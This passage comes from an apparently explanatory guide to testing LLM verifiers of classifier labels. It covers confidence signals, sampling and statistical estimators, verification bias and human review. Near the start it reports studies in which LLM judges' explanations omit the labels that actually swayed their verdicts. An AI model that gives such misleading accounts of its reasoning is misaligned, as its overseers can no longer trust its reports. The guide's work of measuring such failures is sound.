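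*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested a format much closer to ALEX's. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better of two texts and then gave a brief reason. The prompt also included irrelevant labels, such as the year in which each text was supposedly written. Given 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 pairs when it was dated 2025 and the second 1950, but in only 42 when the dates were swapped. At least 30 verdicts therefore depended on the dates, yet no explanation in any of the tests mentioned a label. The models instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

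A label verifier's explanation could easily omit what influenced its verdict, too. In the compliance test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 accepted more of the classifier's errors when it saw the classifier's label. If its explanations resembled those in *The Silent Judge*, they would have cited the message without mentioning the label's influence. An explanation is therefore better treated as an argument to check against the text than as a record of how the verifier decided.

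### Making the verifier quote its evidence

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to tie the verdict more closely to the evidence. They had five small LLMs compare two paraphrases of the same summary, labelled as if different systems had written them. Changing the labels changed the wording of the explanations even when the verdict stayed the same.

In their alternative procedure, the judge first writes notes on each criterion and quotes the words that support them. It can't edit these notes afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the verdict.

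To test how much the labels mattered, Tapwal and colleagues showed the judges reversed labels and then revealed the true ones. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it 76% to 85% of the time, while those with locked notes changed it 5% to 22% of the time. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of locked notes, because judges using them called 82% to 94% of pairs ties when no labels were shown, and a judge that nearly always calls a tie has less reason to change its verdict. The results also have no confidence intervals.

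The idea is still easy to try on labels. Before giving a verdict, a verifier could copy out the words relevant to the rule, such as "I've been told I may have social anxiety". Software can at least check that the quoted words occur in the post, which it can't do for a paraphrase.

Sending the explanation to another LLM for approval is riskier. Tsymbalov suggests this as a possible extension, but *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that explanations can weaken the check. When a wrong answer came with a plausible explanation, 14 judges rejected it about 13 percentage points less often on average. Of the answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted 36% to 39% when a plausible explanation was added, but only 10% when the added explanation was empty and gave no support for the answer. A second verifier may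 do better if it doesn't see the first one's explanation.

### What the wording of an explanation gives away

Even an unfaithful explanation can help predict errors if LLMs write differently when they are wrong. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, tested this on transcripts of maths lessons. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled what teachers said as one of six teaching moves, such as restating a student's answer or pressing for reasoning, and briefly explained each label. The researchers then trained a simple word-based model on the explanations alone to predict whether each label matched the experts'.

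On 6,110 held-out labels, the best detector reached an F1 of 0.83. This F1 treats right labels as the positives, so it doesn't directly measure how well the detector catches errors. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 54% of the labels were right, so calling every label right would already give an F1 of 0.70. The same figures imply that the detector caught 76% of the wrong labels and wrongly flagged 15% of the right ones.

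That is a real signal, and a better one than many LLM verifiers provide. But nearly half the labels in this study were wrong. If a classifier were wrong on 10% of texts, only 37% of the labels flagged by a detector with the same true and false positive rates would be wrong, and overturning them in a two-label task would lower accuracy.

The signal also varied between models and labels. F1 exceeded 0.85 for GPT-5 and o3 but was 0.75 for Claude. Detectors trained for a single teaching move reached 0.86 on pressing for accuracy, but 0.48 on pressing for reasoning and 0.46 on getting students to relate to each other's ideas.

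Explanations for wrong labels were usually longer and contained more hedges such as "might" and "could" and more phrases such as "I think". Explanations for right labels used more causal words such as "because", but the rates were only 0.18 and 0.12 per 100 words. At either rate, a 20-word explanation will almost never contain a causal word, so these words can't help much in judging an individual label.

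Hedging words can also mislead, because they don't always express the verifier's doubt about its label. In the paper's example of a hedged explanation, the teacher clarifies "the idea that the measurement might not be the whole volume". Here, "might" is part of the idea the teacher is clarifying. Similarly, an explanation that quotes "I may have social anxiety" would look hedged even if the verifier was sure of its label.

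The detector may also have learned which labels are usually right, since it can infer the label "pressing for accuracy" from words like "precise" and "term" in the explanation. Comparing it with a detector given only the label would show how much the explanation adds. A verifier project would need to run that comparison on its own data, because these LLMs were explaining their own labels rather than checking a classifier's.

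### Three ways to measure confidence

A project can get a confidence from the verifier in three main ways:

- Stated confidence: the LLM writes a percentage along with its verdict.
- Token probability: software reads the probability that the LLM gave to the verdict token, such as 1 for accept or 0 for reject.
- Agreement across runs: the LLM judges the same label several times with some randomness, and software counts how often it gives the most common verdict.

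A verifier's stated confidence, its token probability and its agreement across repeated runs can differ widely on one post. A verifier that rejects the *diagnosed* label might state 95% confidence, give the token for "reject" a probability of 0.80, and reject the label in seven runs out of ten.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the three signals on 50 hard science questions answered by GPT-4.1-mini. Being right had a correlation of 0.31 with agreement across runs, 0.21 with stated confidence, and 0.19 with the probability of "True" when the model judged its own answer. But stated confidence worked best for choosing which answers to keep. With so few questions, all these differences could be due to chance. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that past studies reached different conclusions, and that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better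 even on the same answers.

A verifier's stated confidence can be used with any LLM, but *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that the numbers cluster on a few values. If a verifier writes "95" for most posts, a threshold has to keep all of those verdicts or none. The paper suggests also using the probabilities of the other digits the LLM could have written, which makes the scale continuous. Measuring agreement across runs needs several calls per label, and a verifier that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

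Token probability needs only one short call, but some providers don't expose it. It is also only useful if the LLM opens with its verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three Qwen3 judges opened with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs of texts, compared with under 3% for two other models. Software can still pick a verdict by comparing the probabilities of the two options, but on those pairs the result mostly depended on which text came first. Swapping the texts changed 89.7% of these forced verdicts, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its full answer. Some judges also opened with one verdict and then reached the other after reasoning, on up to 5.5% of pairs.

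A developer can check for the main problem without gold labels by counting how often the verifier's output starts with a verdict. Tsymbalov's prompt makes the problem less likely by placing an answer marker just before the token the software reads.

### Reading the probability after reasoning

Tsymbalov tested combining written reasoning with a token probability, using Qwen2.5 32B. The model wrote its arguments, the software removed the final answer, and the model then gave a probability for yes or no. Thresholds tuned on separate data determined which cases were uncertain enough to go to a person.

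| Qwen's method | Labels answered | Verdicts matching the experts | Accepted labels that were right | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, no threshold | 100% | 79.8% | 84.7% | 63.7% |
| No reasoning, threshold | 54% | 85.3% | 94.0% | 68.6% |
| Reasoning first, no threshold | 100% | 79.7% | 85.1% | 65.4% |
| Reasoning first, threshold | 47% | 76.5% | 86.1% | 66.3% |

When the verifier answered without reasoning, the confidence threshold removed many of the doubtful verdicts, and the share of accepted labels that were correct rose by nine points. When the verifier reasoned first, the threshold set aside more than half of the labels but made both acceptances and rejections only about one point more reliable.

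Overall accuracy fell from 79.7% to 76.5% with the threshold. If both rows cover the same labels, the published rates imply that the threshold removed about two-thirds of the acceptances but only a sixth of the rejections. Qwen's rejections were much less reliable than its acceptances, so accuracy on the remaining labels dropped. A different threshold might have avoided that drop, but it could not have restored information that the probabilities no longer carried.

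Tsymbalov's explanation is that reasoning pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Once the model has written several sentences against a label, "no" is the natural continuation, even if those sentences are mistaken. The probability then mostly measures whether the verdict follows from the written argument, not whether the argument is right. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. When Tsymbalov trained Llama to classify customer requests, its probabilities also moved towards 0 and 1, and thresholds became harder to choose.

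A project that wants both a probability and an explanation can get them from separate calls, with no reasoning in the call for the probability. It then has to decide what to do when the two calls disagree, and the disagreement may be a useful reason to send the label to a person. Agreement across runs is another way to gauge confidence, because each run writes a new argument and can reach a different verdict. Thresholds need regular retuning in any case, and Tsymbalov warns that they are unlikely to carry over to another model, language or dataset.

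### Do LLMs act on the confidence they state?

Some prompts let the LLM set the threshold. ALEX told GPT-3.5 to accept most uncertain labels, which works only if the model can tell which cases are uncertain and changes its verdict accordingly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the second condition on ten LLMs. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining to answer scored 0. The prompt stated λ, which ranged from 0.1 to 100.

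The formula for overturning labels when mistakes are serious also applies here. If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 91% for a penalty of 10, as for the clinic that considers one missed diagnosis as bad as ten needless referrals, and 99% for a penalty of 100.

As the penalty rose, the models kept answering almost everything, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. The models date from 2025 and several are small, so stronger ones may respond better.

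Wang and colleagues then applied the formula themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. These scores are divided by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties. The stated confidence therefore contained information that the models had not used.

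But even with the outside threshold, all ten models still scored below 0, the score a model would get for never answering. They were badly overconfident on these questions. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% but answered at most about half of them correctly. The outside threshold also helped on graduate-level science questions, where the models were more accurate, but it helped less.

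The verifier's confidence threshold should therefore be set in the software, using labelled examples. The clinic needs to find the stated confidence above which at least 91% of the verifier's rejections of a *diagnosed* label are right, and there may be no such value. It shouldn't overturn the label just because the verifier's stated confidence is 91%.

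## How should a verifier be tested before it may overturn labels?

Experts have to check a sample of the verifier's verdicts, because neither its explanations nor its confidence can establish that the labels it flags are safe to overturn. The sample has to include labels the verifier accepted, because those contain all the errors it missed.

### Two random samples

The test needs a batch of texts like those the system will handle, none of them used to train the classifier or tune the prompt. It has five steps:

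1. Run the classifier and the verifier on the whole batch and store every verdict.
2. Draw one random sample from the flagged labels and another from the accepted ones.
3. Shuffle the two samples together and have experts label each text from the written rules, without seeing the classifier's label or the verdict.
4. Compare the experts' labels with the classifier's.
5. Scale each sample's results up to the group it came from.

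Suppose the verifier flags 400 of 10,000 labels. Experts label 200 texts from the flagged group and 300 from the accepted group.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the batch | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| Labels sampled | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Wrong labels in the sample | 120 | 6 | 126 |
| Estimated wrong labels in the batch | 240 | 192 | 432 |
| Estimated right labels in the batch | 160 | 9,408 | 9,568 |

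The estimated catch rate is 240 out of 432, or 56%, and the false-alarm rate is 160 out of 9,568, or 1.7%. In a two-label task, overturning all 400 flagged labels would correct 240 and make 160 wrong, raising accuracy from 95.7% to 96.5%.

The scaling matters because each sampled flag stands for two labels and each sampled acceptance for 32. Pooling the 500 texts without scaling would give badly wrong estimates of both rates, with the verifier appearing to catch 95% of errors (120 of 126) and reject 21% of correct labels.

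Experts who see the classifier's label may anchor on it, as GPT-4.1 did in the compliance test. If they label the texts without seeing it, they also produce a gold label for each text instead of a yes or no. In a task with many labels, the project team can then count how often the verifier's replacement label is right.

Even a few expert mistakes can noticeably inflate the error estimate. If the experts mislabelled 1% of the accepted texts, they would add about three false errors to the six real ones, or 96 to the estimate for the batch. Rechecking only the texts where an expert disagreed with the classifier would remove some false errors but miss any real ones the expert had overlooked. It is safer for two experts to label every sampled text and a third to settle their disagreements, with none of them seeing the classifier's label.

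### How many labels to check

Six errors in 300 is compatible with a true error rate of about 0.7% to 4.3%. The verifier could therefore have missed between 70 and 410 errors, so its catch rate could be anywhere from 37% to 77%, even if the count of 240 caught errors is exact.

The width of the range for the catch rate depends mainly on how many errors the experts find. If they checked four times as many accepted labels and found 24 errors, the catch rate would lie between about 46% and 66%. If they found no errors in 300, up to 1% of the accepted labels, or 96, could still be wrong.

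A project can narrow the interval for missed errors, without checking more labels overall, by taking a larger share of the sample from accepted labels that are likely to be wrong. Suppose 1,600 accepted labels have low classifier confidence and 10% of them are wrong, while the other 8,000 have an error rate of 0.4%. Checking 150 from each group, instead of 300 at random, makes the interval about a quarter narrower. The drawback is that each error found in the high-confidence sample adds about 53 to the estimated number of missed errors.

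In a two-label task, the project can decide whether to overturn labels without using the accepted sample. Overturning doesn't change the accepted labels, so the net gain depends only on the number of flags and the flag precision. With 120 wrong labels in 200 flags, flag precision is between about 53% and 67%, and overturning would add between 20 and 135 correct labels per 10,000. If the experts had found 60 wrong labels in 100 flags, the interval would have started just below 50%, and the project couldn't have ruled out a loss.

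The accepted sample shows how many errors would remain and whether a different verifier could catch many more. All these intervals assume the texts are independent. If a few authors wrote many of the posts, the true uncertainty is larger. In that case, the project should sample one post per author or calculate the interval by resampling authors.

### Why checking only the flags gives biased results

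Spending the whole budget on the flags, where most of the known errors are, can bias the test of the verifier. Medical researchers have long had the same problem, because doctors mostly send patients for an expensive, definitive examination after a cheaper test comes back positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this makes the cheaper test look better at finding disease than it is, and worse at clearing healthy people. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this effect, called verification bias, in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

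Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among patients with biopsies, the scan appears to catch 91% of the disease (50 of 55). Scaling each group's biopsy results up to its full size lowers the figure to 57%.

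Scaling up works poorly when very few missed cases are found. In the same example, finding two diseased patients among the 40 instead of five would raise the corrected catch rate to 77%, and finding one would raise it to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a published study that reported a corrected catch rate of 100% for a cervical cancer test, which one missed case would have lowered to 70%.

A related practice, discrepant resolution, is even closer to how LLM verifiers are used. Researchers compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, apply a better test only where the two disagree, and assume both are right where they agree. Guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, rejects this practice. In its example of 220 people, the two tests disagree on nine. Resolving those nine raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, and the new test then seems to find 45 of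 46 people with the condition. It actually finds 44 of 51, because both tests missed the same six people. Flipping a coin instead of using the better test would also have raised the apparent agreement.

When an LLM verifies a classifier's labels, the classifier is the older test and the LLM is the new one. If people check only the labels the LLM flags, they never see the posts where the classifier was wrong and the LLM accepted its label.

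The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving disagreements alone, but it can be done with outside information. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* describes a comparison of two versions of a medical model in which experts reviewed only 307 of 4,302 episodes. The estimates were close to those from a separate validation, but some intervals were wider because the method relied on other uncertain inputs. A labelling project could use a similar approach if it already knew the classifier's error rate on the same kind of posts. If an error rate of 4.3% meant about 430 errors in total, a verifier that caught 240 must have missed about 190.

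The FDA also warns against discarding unclear results. It suggests calculating the measures twice, once with the unclear results counted as positive and once with them counted as negative. A project can treat an LLM's refusals and unreadable verdicts the same way. Dropping posts that the experts found hard to label can also make the verifier look better than it is, since it probably does worst on those posts.

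### Gold labels that an LLM has corrected

Checking only the flagged labels causes a further problem if the project saves the corrected batch as its test set. Suppose reviewers check all 400 flags in the example, fix the 240 wrong labels and treat the whole batch as gold. The gold labels then still contain the 192 errors that were not flagged.

| Measured result | On the corrected labels | True value |
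|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| Verifier's catch rate | 100% | 56% |
| Accuracy after overturning every flag | 98.4% | 96.5% |

The measurement is circular because the verifier helped decide which labels count as right. If the verifier missed an error, the gold labels contain the same error, so the test can't detect the miss. The test would also penalise a better verifier by counting each additional error it caught as a false alarm. Deleting the flagged items instead of correcting them is no safer. Tang and Qu found that doing so made their grammar benchmark easier for language models.

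An LLM can still help build a test set if experts also label a random sample of the items it accepted to estimate how many errors remain. Experts should settle the gold labels for the final test without knowing what the verifier decided.

### Estimating accuracy from the acceptance rate

After the test, the verifier can help track the classifier's accuracy on new posts without new expert labels. Suppose it accepts a share *a* of the labels in a new batch. If θ is the classifier's true accuracy, *s* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

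*a* = θ(1 − *f*) + (1 − θ)(1 − *s*)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*a* + *s* − 1) / (*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges because it remains valid when the share of right answers changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

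In the worked example, *s* is 0.556 and *f* is 0.017. If the verifier accepts 94% of next month's labels instead of 96%, the formula gives an accuracy of about 92%, down from 95.7%. But the catch rate is uncertain, and at the ends of its interval, the same 94% acceptance rate gives an accuracy of 88% or 94%.

The formula is unreliable when *s* is close to *f*. Such a verifier rejects right and wrong labels about equally often, so its acceptance rate carries almost no information about accuracy. Dividing by a number near zero also turns small measurement errors into large ones.

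The correction can also give an impossible accuracy, above 100%, if the verifier flags fewer labels than its false-alarm rate predicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction to count similar pairs of reviews and sets impossible estimates to zero. But zero may be far from the truth, and no formula can recover errors from a verifier that never flags any. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which an LLM judge flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects.

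The most dangerous mistake is to use error rates measured on another model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used one judge, Mistral Large, to compare how well two models answered biology questions. The difference *s* − *f* was 0.38 for the first model's answers and only 0.09 for the second's. The second model was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the raw verdicts. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with shared error rates widened the apparent deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. A project that retrained its classifier but kept the old error rates could reject an improvement on equally misleading statistical evidence. The regression that Jain and colleagues use to correct for lenient verifiers also assumes that error rates are stable.

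Even when the assumption holds, experts may get a better estimate by labelling a random sample and ignoring the verifier. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the corrected estimate has lower variance than the random-sample estimate for the same number of expert labels. For a classifier that is 95% accurate, a verifier that is equally good on right and wrong labels must be right about 96% of the time. The verifier in the worked example falls well short of that. None of the seven LLM judges they checked met the condition on a benchmark of chatbot preferences, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. The formula is therefore most useful for monitoring between tests, when there are no new expert labels.

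### Combining verdicts with new expert labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small random sample of expert labels to correct an estimate based on many LLM verdicts. Suppose the verifier accepts 96% of the labels in a batch. In a random sample of 500, it accepts 95%, while experts find that 94% are right. The verifier's acceptance rate is one point too high in the sample, so the basic method subtracts one point from 96% and estimates that 95% of the batch's labels are right.

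A later version, PPI++, starts from the experts' figure and uses the verdicts only as far as they help:

θ = experts' accuracy in the sample + λ(acceptance rate in the batch − acceptance rate in the sample)

The basic method is the case where λ is 1. PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the verdicts are uninformative, λ falls towards zero and the estimate depends on the expert labels alone, so a poor verifier does little harm. This is the main advantage of PPI++ over the Rogan–Gladen formula. For the verifier in the worked example, λ would be about 0.58, and 500 expert labels combined with the verdicts would give about the same precision as 730 expert labels alone.

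The method assumes that the expert sample comes from the same population as the rest of the batch. Lee and colleagues show that the basic version becomes biased if the classifier's accuracy on the sample differs from its accuracy on the rest, even when the verifier's error rates stay the same. A new classifier or a new kind of post therefore needs a new expert sample. In Fiedler's tests, PPI++ was the most reliable of the methods compared, but in biology it still estimated a lead of 14 or 15 points when the true lead was 4.8.

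The method estimates accuracy for the whole batch, with an uncertainty interval. It doesn't identify which labels are wrong, so even a precise estimate doesn't justify letting the verifier overturn any of them.

### Testing whether an LLM can replace an annotator

The methods above treat the experts' label as the truth. But on subjective tasks, annotators often disagree, and even a good human annotator won't always match the majority. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) therefore compare an LLM with individual human annotators in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*.

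Their test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 texts. It leaves out one annotator at a time and counts how often the LLM agrees with the others at least as well as that person does, and how often the person does at least as well as the LLM. Suppose two annotators label the invented post "I've been told I may have social anxiety" as *not diagnosed*, and the left-out annotator labels it *diagnosed*. An LLM that chose *not diagnosed* would agree with the others better than that person on this text. A statistical test compares the two counts, with an allowance for the higher cost of human work. The LLM passes if it wins this comparison against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests. On nine of ten datasets, at least one LLM passed with at least one prompt.

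*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same annotators label all the texts, which many projects can't meet. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each text, swaps one for the LLM's and measures whether agreement falls. By default, an LLM passes only if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. About 100 texts were often enough. Across 18 LLMs and 20 datasets, LLMs passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% when each used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where people agree at least fairly well with each other, since otherwise there is no shared judgement for the LLM to match.

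Passing either test justifies using the LLM in place of one more annotator, but not letting it overrule a classifier, which may also be better than an individual annotator. A project could give the classifier the same test and compare the results. The tests also provide little information about the catch rate. If 4.3% of the classifier's labels are wrong, a random sample of 100 texts will contain about four errors, and an LLM could miss all of them and still pass.

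### Overturning only the safest flags

Selective judging lets the verifier act only when its confidence is above a threshold, and uses expert labels to guarantee how often it will then be right. The clinic that needs a flag precision of 91% could use this method, but a target of 80% makes a simpler example. The project fixes the target and a confidence level of 95% before looking at the results. It then starts with the strictest of a planned series of thresholds and relaxes it one step at a time:

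| Sampled flags above the threshold | Labels that were wrong | Flag precision in the sample | Lower bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | 92% | 83% |
| 100 | 85 | 85% | 78% |

The first threshold passes. The second fails, because an observed precision of 85% in 100 flags could still come from a true precision below 80%. Testing stops there, and only flags above the first threshold are used to overturn labels, which would be about 120 of the 400 in the batch. Stopping at the first failure matters because someone who tries many thresholds and picks the best will sometimes pick one that passed by luck.

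The guarantee assumes that future flags come from the same population as the sampled ones. It covers the average over all flags above the threshold, so the verifier could still be wrong about most flags on one rare label. It also depends on a confidence score that ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. If the score is uninformative, there may be no threshold that passes, in which case the software should not overturn any labels.

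The same method can certify accepted labels, but high accuracy targets require experts to check many of them. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the accepted labels above a threshold are wrong, experts would have to check 299 of them and find no errors.

### When to repeat the test

Test results apply only to the combination of LLM, prompt, classifier and data that was tested. A provider can change a hosted LLM without changing its name, which is why Kim and colleagues describe their results for citation checkers as dated snapshots. Even a small prompt edit needs a new test, because it can change both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

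The verifier also needs to be tested again after the classifier is retrained, because flag precision depends on the classifier's error rate. If the error rate in the worked example fell from 4.3% to 2%, flag precision would drop from 60% to about 40%.

New data can also change the verifier's rates. The false-alarm rate rose for 10 of the 12 LLMs, by up to eight points, between two of Kim and colleagues' test sets. Most of the LLMs also rejected too many references to papers published after their training data ended. A verifier for health posts could have the same problem with a new drug or a new name for a disease.

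Repeating the test doesn't always require new expert labels. The experts labelled the 500 texts without seeing the classifier's labels, so the project can test a new LLM, prompt or classifier on the same texts and keep the original weights. If a new verifier rejected 100 of the 120 errors in the flagged sample and three of the six in the accepted sample, its estimated catch rate would be 296 out of 432, or 69%. The texts must stay out of the classifier's training data, and a team that keeps adjusting its prompt to do well on them will eventually need new ones. If the incoming posts or the labelling rules change, the old sample no longer represents the task, and experts have to label a new one.

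## What should people review by hand?

After testing its verifier, a project team has to decide which labels people should review. In the same worked example, 432 of the 10,000 labels in a two-label task are wrong. The verifier flags 400 labels, 240 of them wrong, and accepts the other 192 errors.

### Four policies for one batch

The table compares four policies. It assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and cost 50 cents a label, as Walmart's annotators do. The second policy uses the confidence threshold from the selective-judging example. About 120 flags clear the threshold, and the software overturns all of those labels, roughly 110 of which are wrong. People review the other 280 flags.

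| Policy | Labels reviewed | Cost | Missed errors left | Right labels ruined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturn every flag | 0 | $0 | 192 | 160 | 96.5% |
| Overturn the surest flags, review the doubtful ones | 280 | $140 | 192 | 10 | 98.0% |
| Review every flag | 400 | $200 | 192 | 0 | 98.1% |
| Review every flag and 300 random accepted labels | 700 | $350 | 186 | 0 | 98.1% |

People's time is best spent on the 280 doubtful flags. Only 46% of those labels are wrong, so overturning them all would ruin slightly more labels than it fixed. Reviewing them by hand instead prevents 150 errors, or about one for every two reviews. Reviewing the 120 surest flags as well prevents only ten more, or one for every 12 reviews. That may still be worth $60 if changing a correct label does serious harm, and a few hundred flags are few enough to review by hand. Jiang and colleagues also suggested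 manual review for ALEX when rejections were few.

A project with no reviewers shouldn't overturn all 400 flagged labels either. Overturning only the 120 with the surest flags would leave 332 errors, 20 fewer than overturning all 400.

The first three policies don't fix any of the 192 missed errors. Reviewing 300 random accepted labels would fix about six of them, so it is mainly useful for measurement. To fix more, people should review accepted labels with low classifier confidence. If 10% of those are wrong, as in the earlier example, 300 reviews would fix about 30.

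### Is LLM disagreement a useful screen?

All of this depends on errors being much more common among flagged labels than among the rest. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, using 160 items from each of four public datasets. Each item pairs a source text with a second text, and the label records whether the second is consistent with the first. Four LLMs (GPT-4, PaLM2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) labelled every item under four different prompts, without seeing the existing label. The researchers averaged the resulting probabilities and chose the more likely label. Where this differed from the existing label, two of them relabelled the item independently, without seeing either label, and then discussed their disagreements.

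In one item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the second text reads, "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset's label was "inconsistent", but the LLMs gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the experts agreed with the LLMs.

| Dataset | Type of text | LLMs disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Implied flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
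| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

These percentages work out to 182 flags across all 640 items, 84 of them on wrong labels. Overturning every flag would therefore have corrected 84 labels but made 98 correct ones wrong. The ensemble was still good at selecting items for experts to review. They found an error in nearly half of the items they checked, while the errors they found make up only 13% of all items. The true error rates could be higher, because the experts didn't relabel the items on which the LLMs agreed with the dataset.

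The ensemble's flags were more often correct when it was more confident. When the LLMs were more than 95% confident in a different label, the existing label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. That is high enough to overturn labels automatically in a two-label task where only accuracy matters, but the clinic needs a 91% chance that a diagnosis is wrong before removing it. Larger ensembles also found errors more reliably than smaller ones, a more encouraging result than those for panels of judges in Kohli's study.

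Nahum and colleagues also corrected training data automatically by flipping the labels that the ensemble confidently rejected. This improved fine-tuned DeBERTa models by up to 4%, and at high confidence it worked better than deleting those items. When they picked items at random, flipping the labels did more harm than deleting the items.

Many of the LLMs' apparent mistakes were errors in the test labels. Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83% and PaLM2's from 71% to 81%. The accuracy of a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the uncorrected datasets fell from 76% to 73%. In a ranking of nine models, GPT-4 moved from third to first and the DeBERTa model fell from second to eighth.

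But checking only disagreements favours the LLMs, as in the FDA's example, because each correction could only move a label towards the ensemble's answer. The direction of the change is believable, but its size is probably somewhat inflated.

The choice of reviewers matters too. Nahum and colleagues had three crowd workers label each of 400 items. The workers agreed with each other barely more than they would have by chance, and their majority labels were close to random when compared with the corrected ones, so having them review the flags would have been little better than guessing. Workers who had labelled more items did better, but most stopped after a few.

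### What share of cases should people see?

In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) cleaned a collection of 34 Chinese datasets by having annotators review every label that didn't match the majority verdict of three LLMs. They kept the other labels. Under this policy, a stricter verifier leaves more items for people to review. In Nahum and colleagues' data, people would have reviewed 17.5% to 39.4% of the items, depending on the dataset.

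A project that can't do that many reviews can use the LLM's verdicts to decide which labels to review first. When Brunello and colleagues checked logical formulas, the LLM could answer yes, no, or "?" for ambiguous sentences and cases of doubt. It also proposed a new formula whenever it didn't answer yes. Reviewers would start with any malformed outputs, then take the "?" items, the noes and finally the yeses. In a simulation with a perfect reviewer, one dataset reached 90% accuracy after about 20% of the items had been reviewed, compared with 76% in random order. A second dataset needed only 5%. In each dataset, the LLM answered yes for about half of the items, and over 97% of those were right.

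Part of that saving comes from automatically replacing formulas with the LLM's new ones, which stay in the data until a person reviews them. This is risky if the data were already good. On a third dataset, which had no errors, the LLM's changes lowered accuracy by up to 5%.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested sending people only the cases where an AI fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker, built at Google DeepMind, searched the web and judged whether sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. Its confidence was the share of up to 50 runs that gave the same answer. People rated the 280 of 1,918 sentences (15%) for which confidence was 62% or lower.

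| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People only, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI only | 87.7% |
| AI, with people on the doubtful 15% | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but on the doubtful sentences they were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Paying a reviewer can therefore be worthwhile even if the verifier is better on average, provided that the verifier's confidence identifies the cases it gets wrong.

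The sentences came from real Gemini responses, but they were checked in an experiment, not a running service. Tsymbalov's thresholds for customer support, which would leave 35% of the yes/no checks to people, also come from a test. How much another project should review by hand depends on its error rates and on how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

### Do reviewers follow the LLM?

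Reviewers make mistakes, sometimes because they follow the verifier. If they accepted half of the 160 false alarms in the worked example, reviewing every flag would leave 272 errors instead of 192, halving the benefit of review over automatic overturning.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly LLM suggestions influence annotators. They had 410 crowd workers mark themes in quotes from community conversations, many of them about vaccination. Without suggestions, the majority choices of five annotators overlapped with 40% of GPT-4's labels. When other annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap was 81% to 87%. The annotators felt more confident with the suggestions but didn't work faster.

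The suggestions also changed the results a researcher would report. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 quotes to 19. GPT-4's F1 was 0.79 against labels from people who saw the suggestions and 0.47 against labels from people working alone. The themes are open to interpretation, so some of the changes may have been improvements. But a reviewer's approval of a suggestion is weak evidence that it is right if the reviewer saw it before choosing a label.

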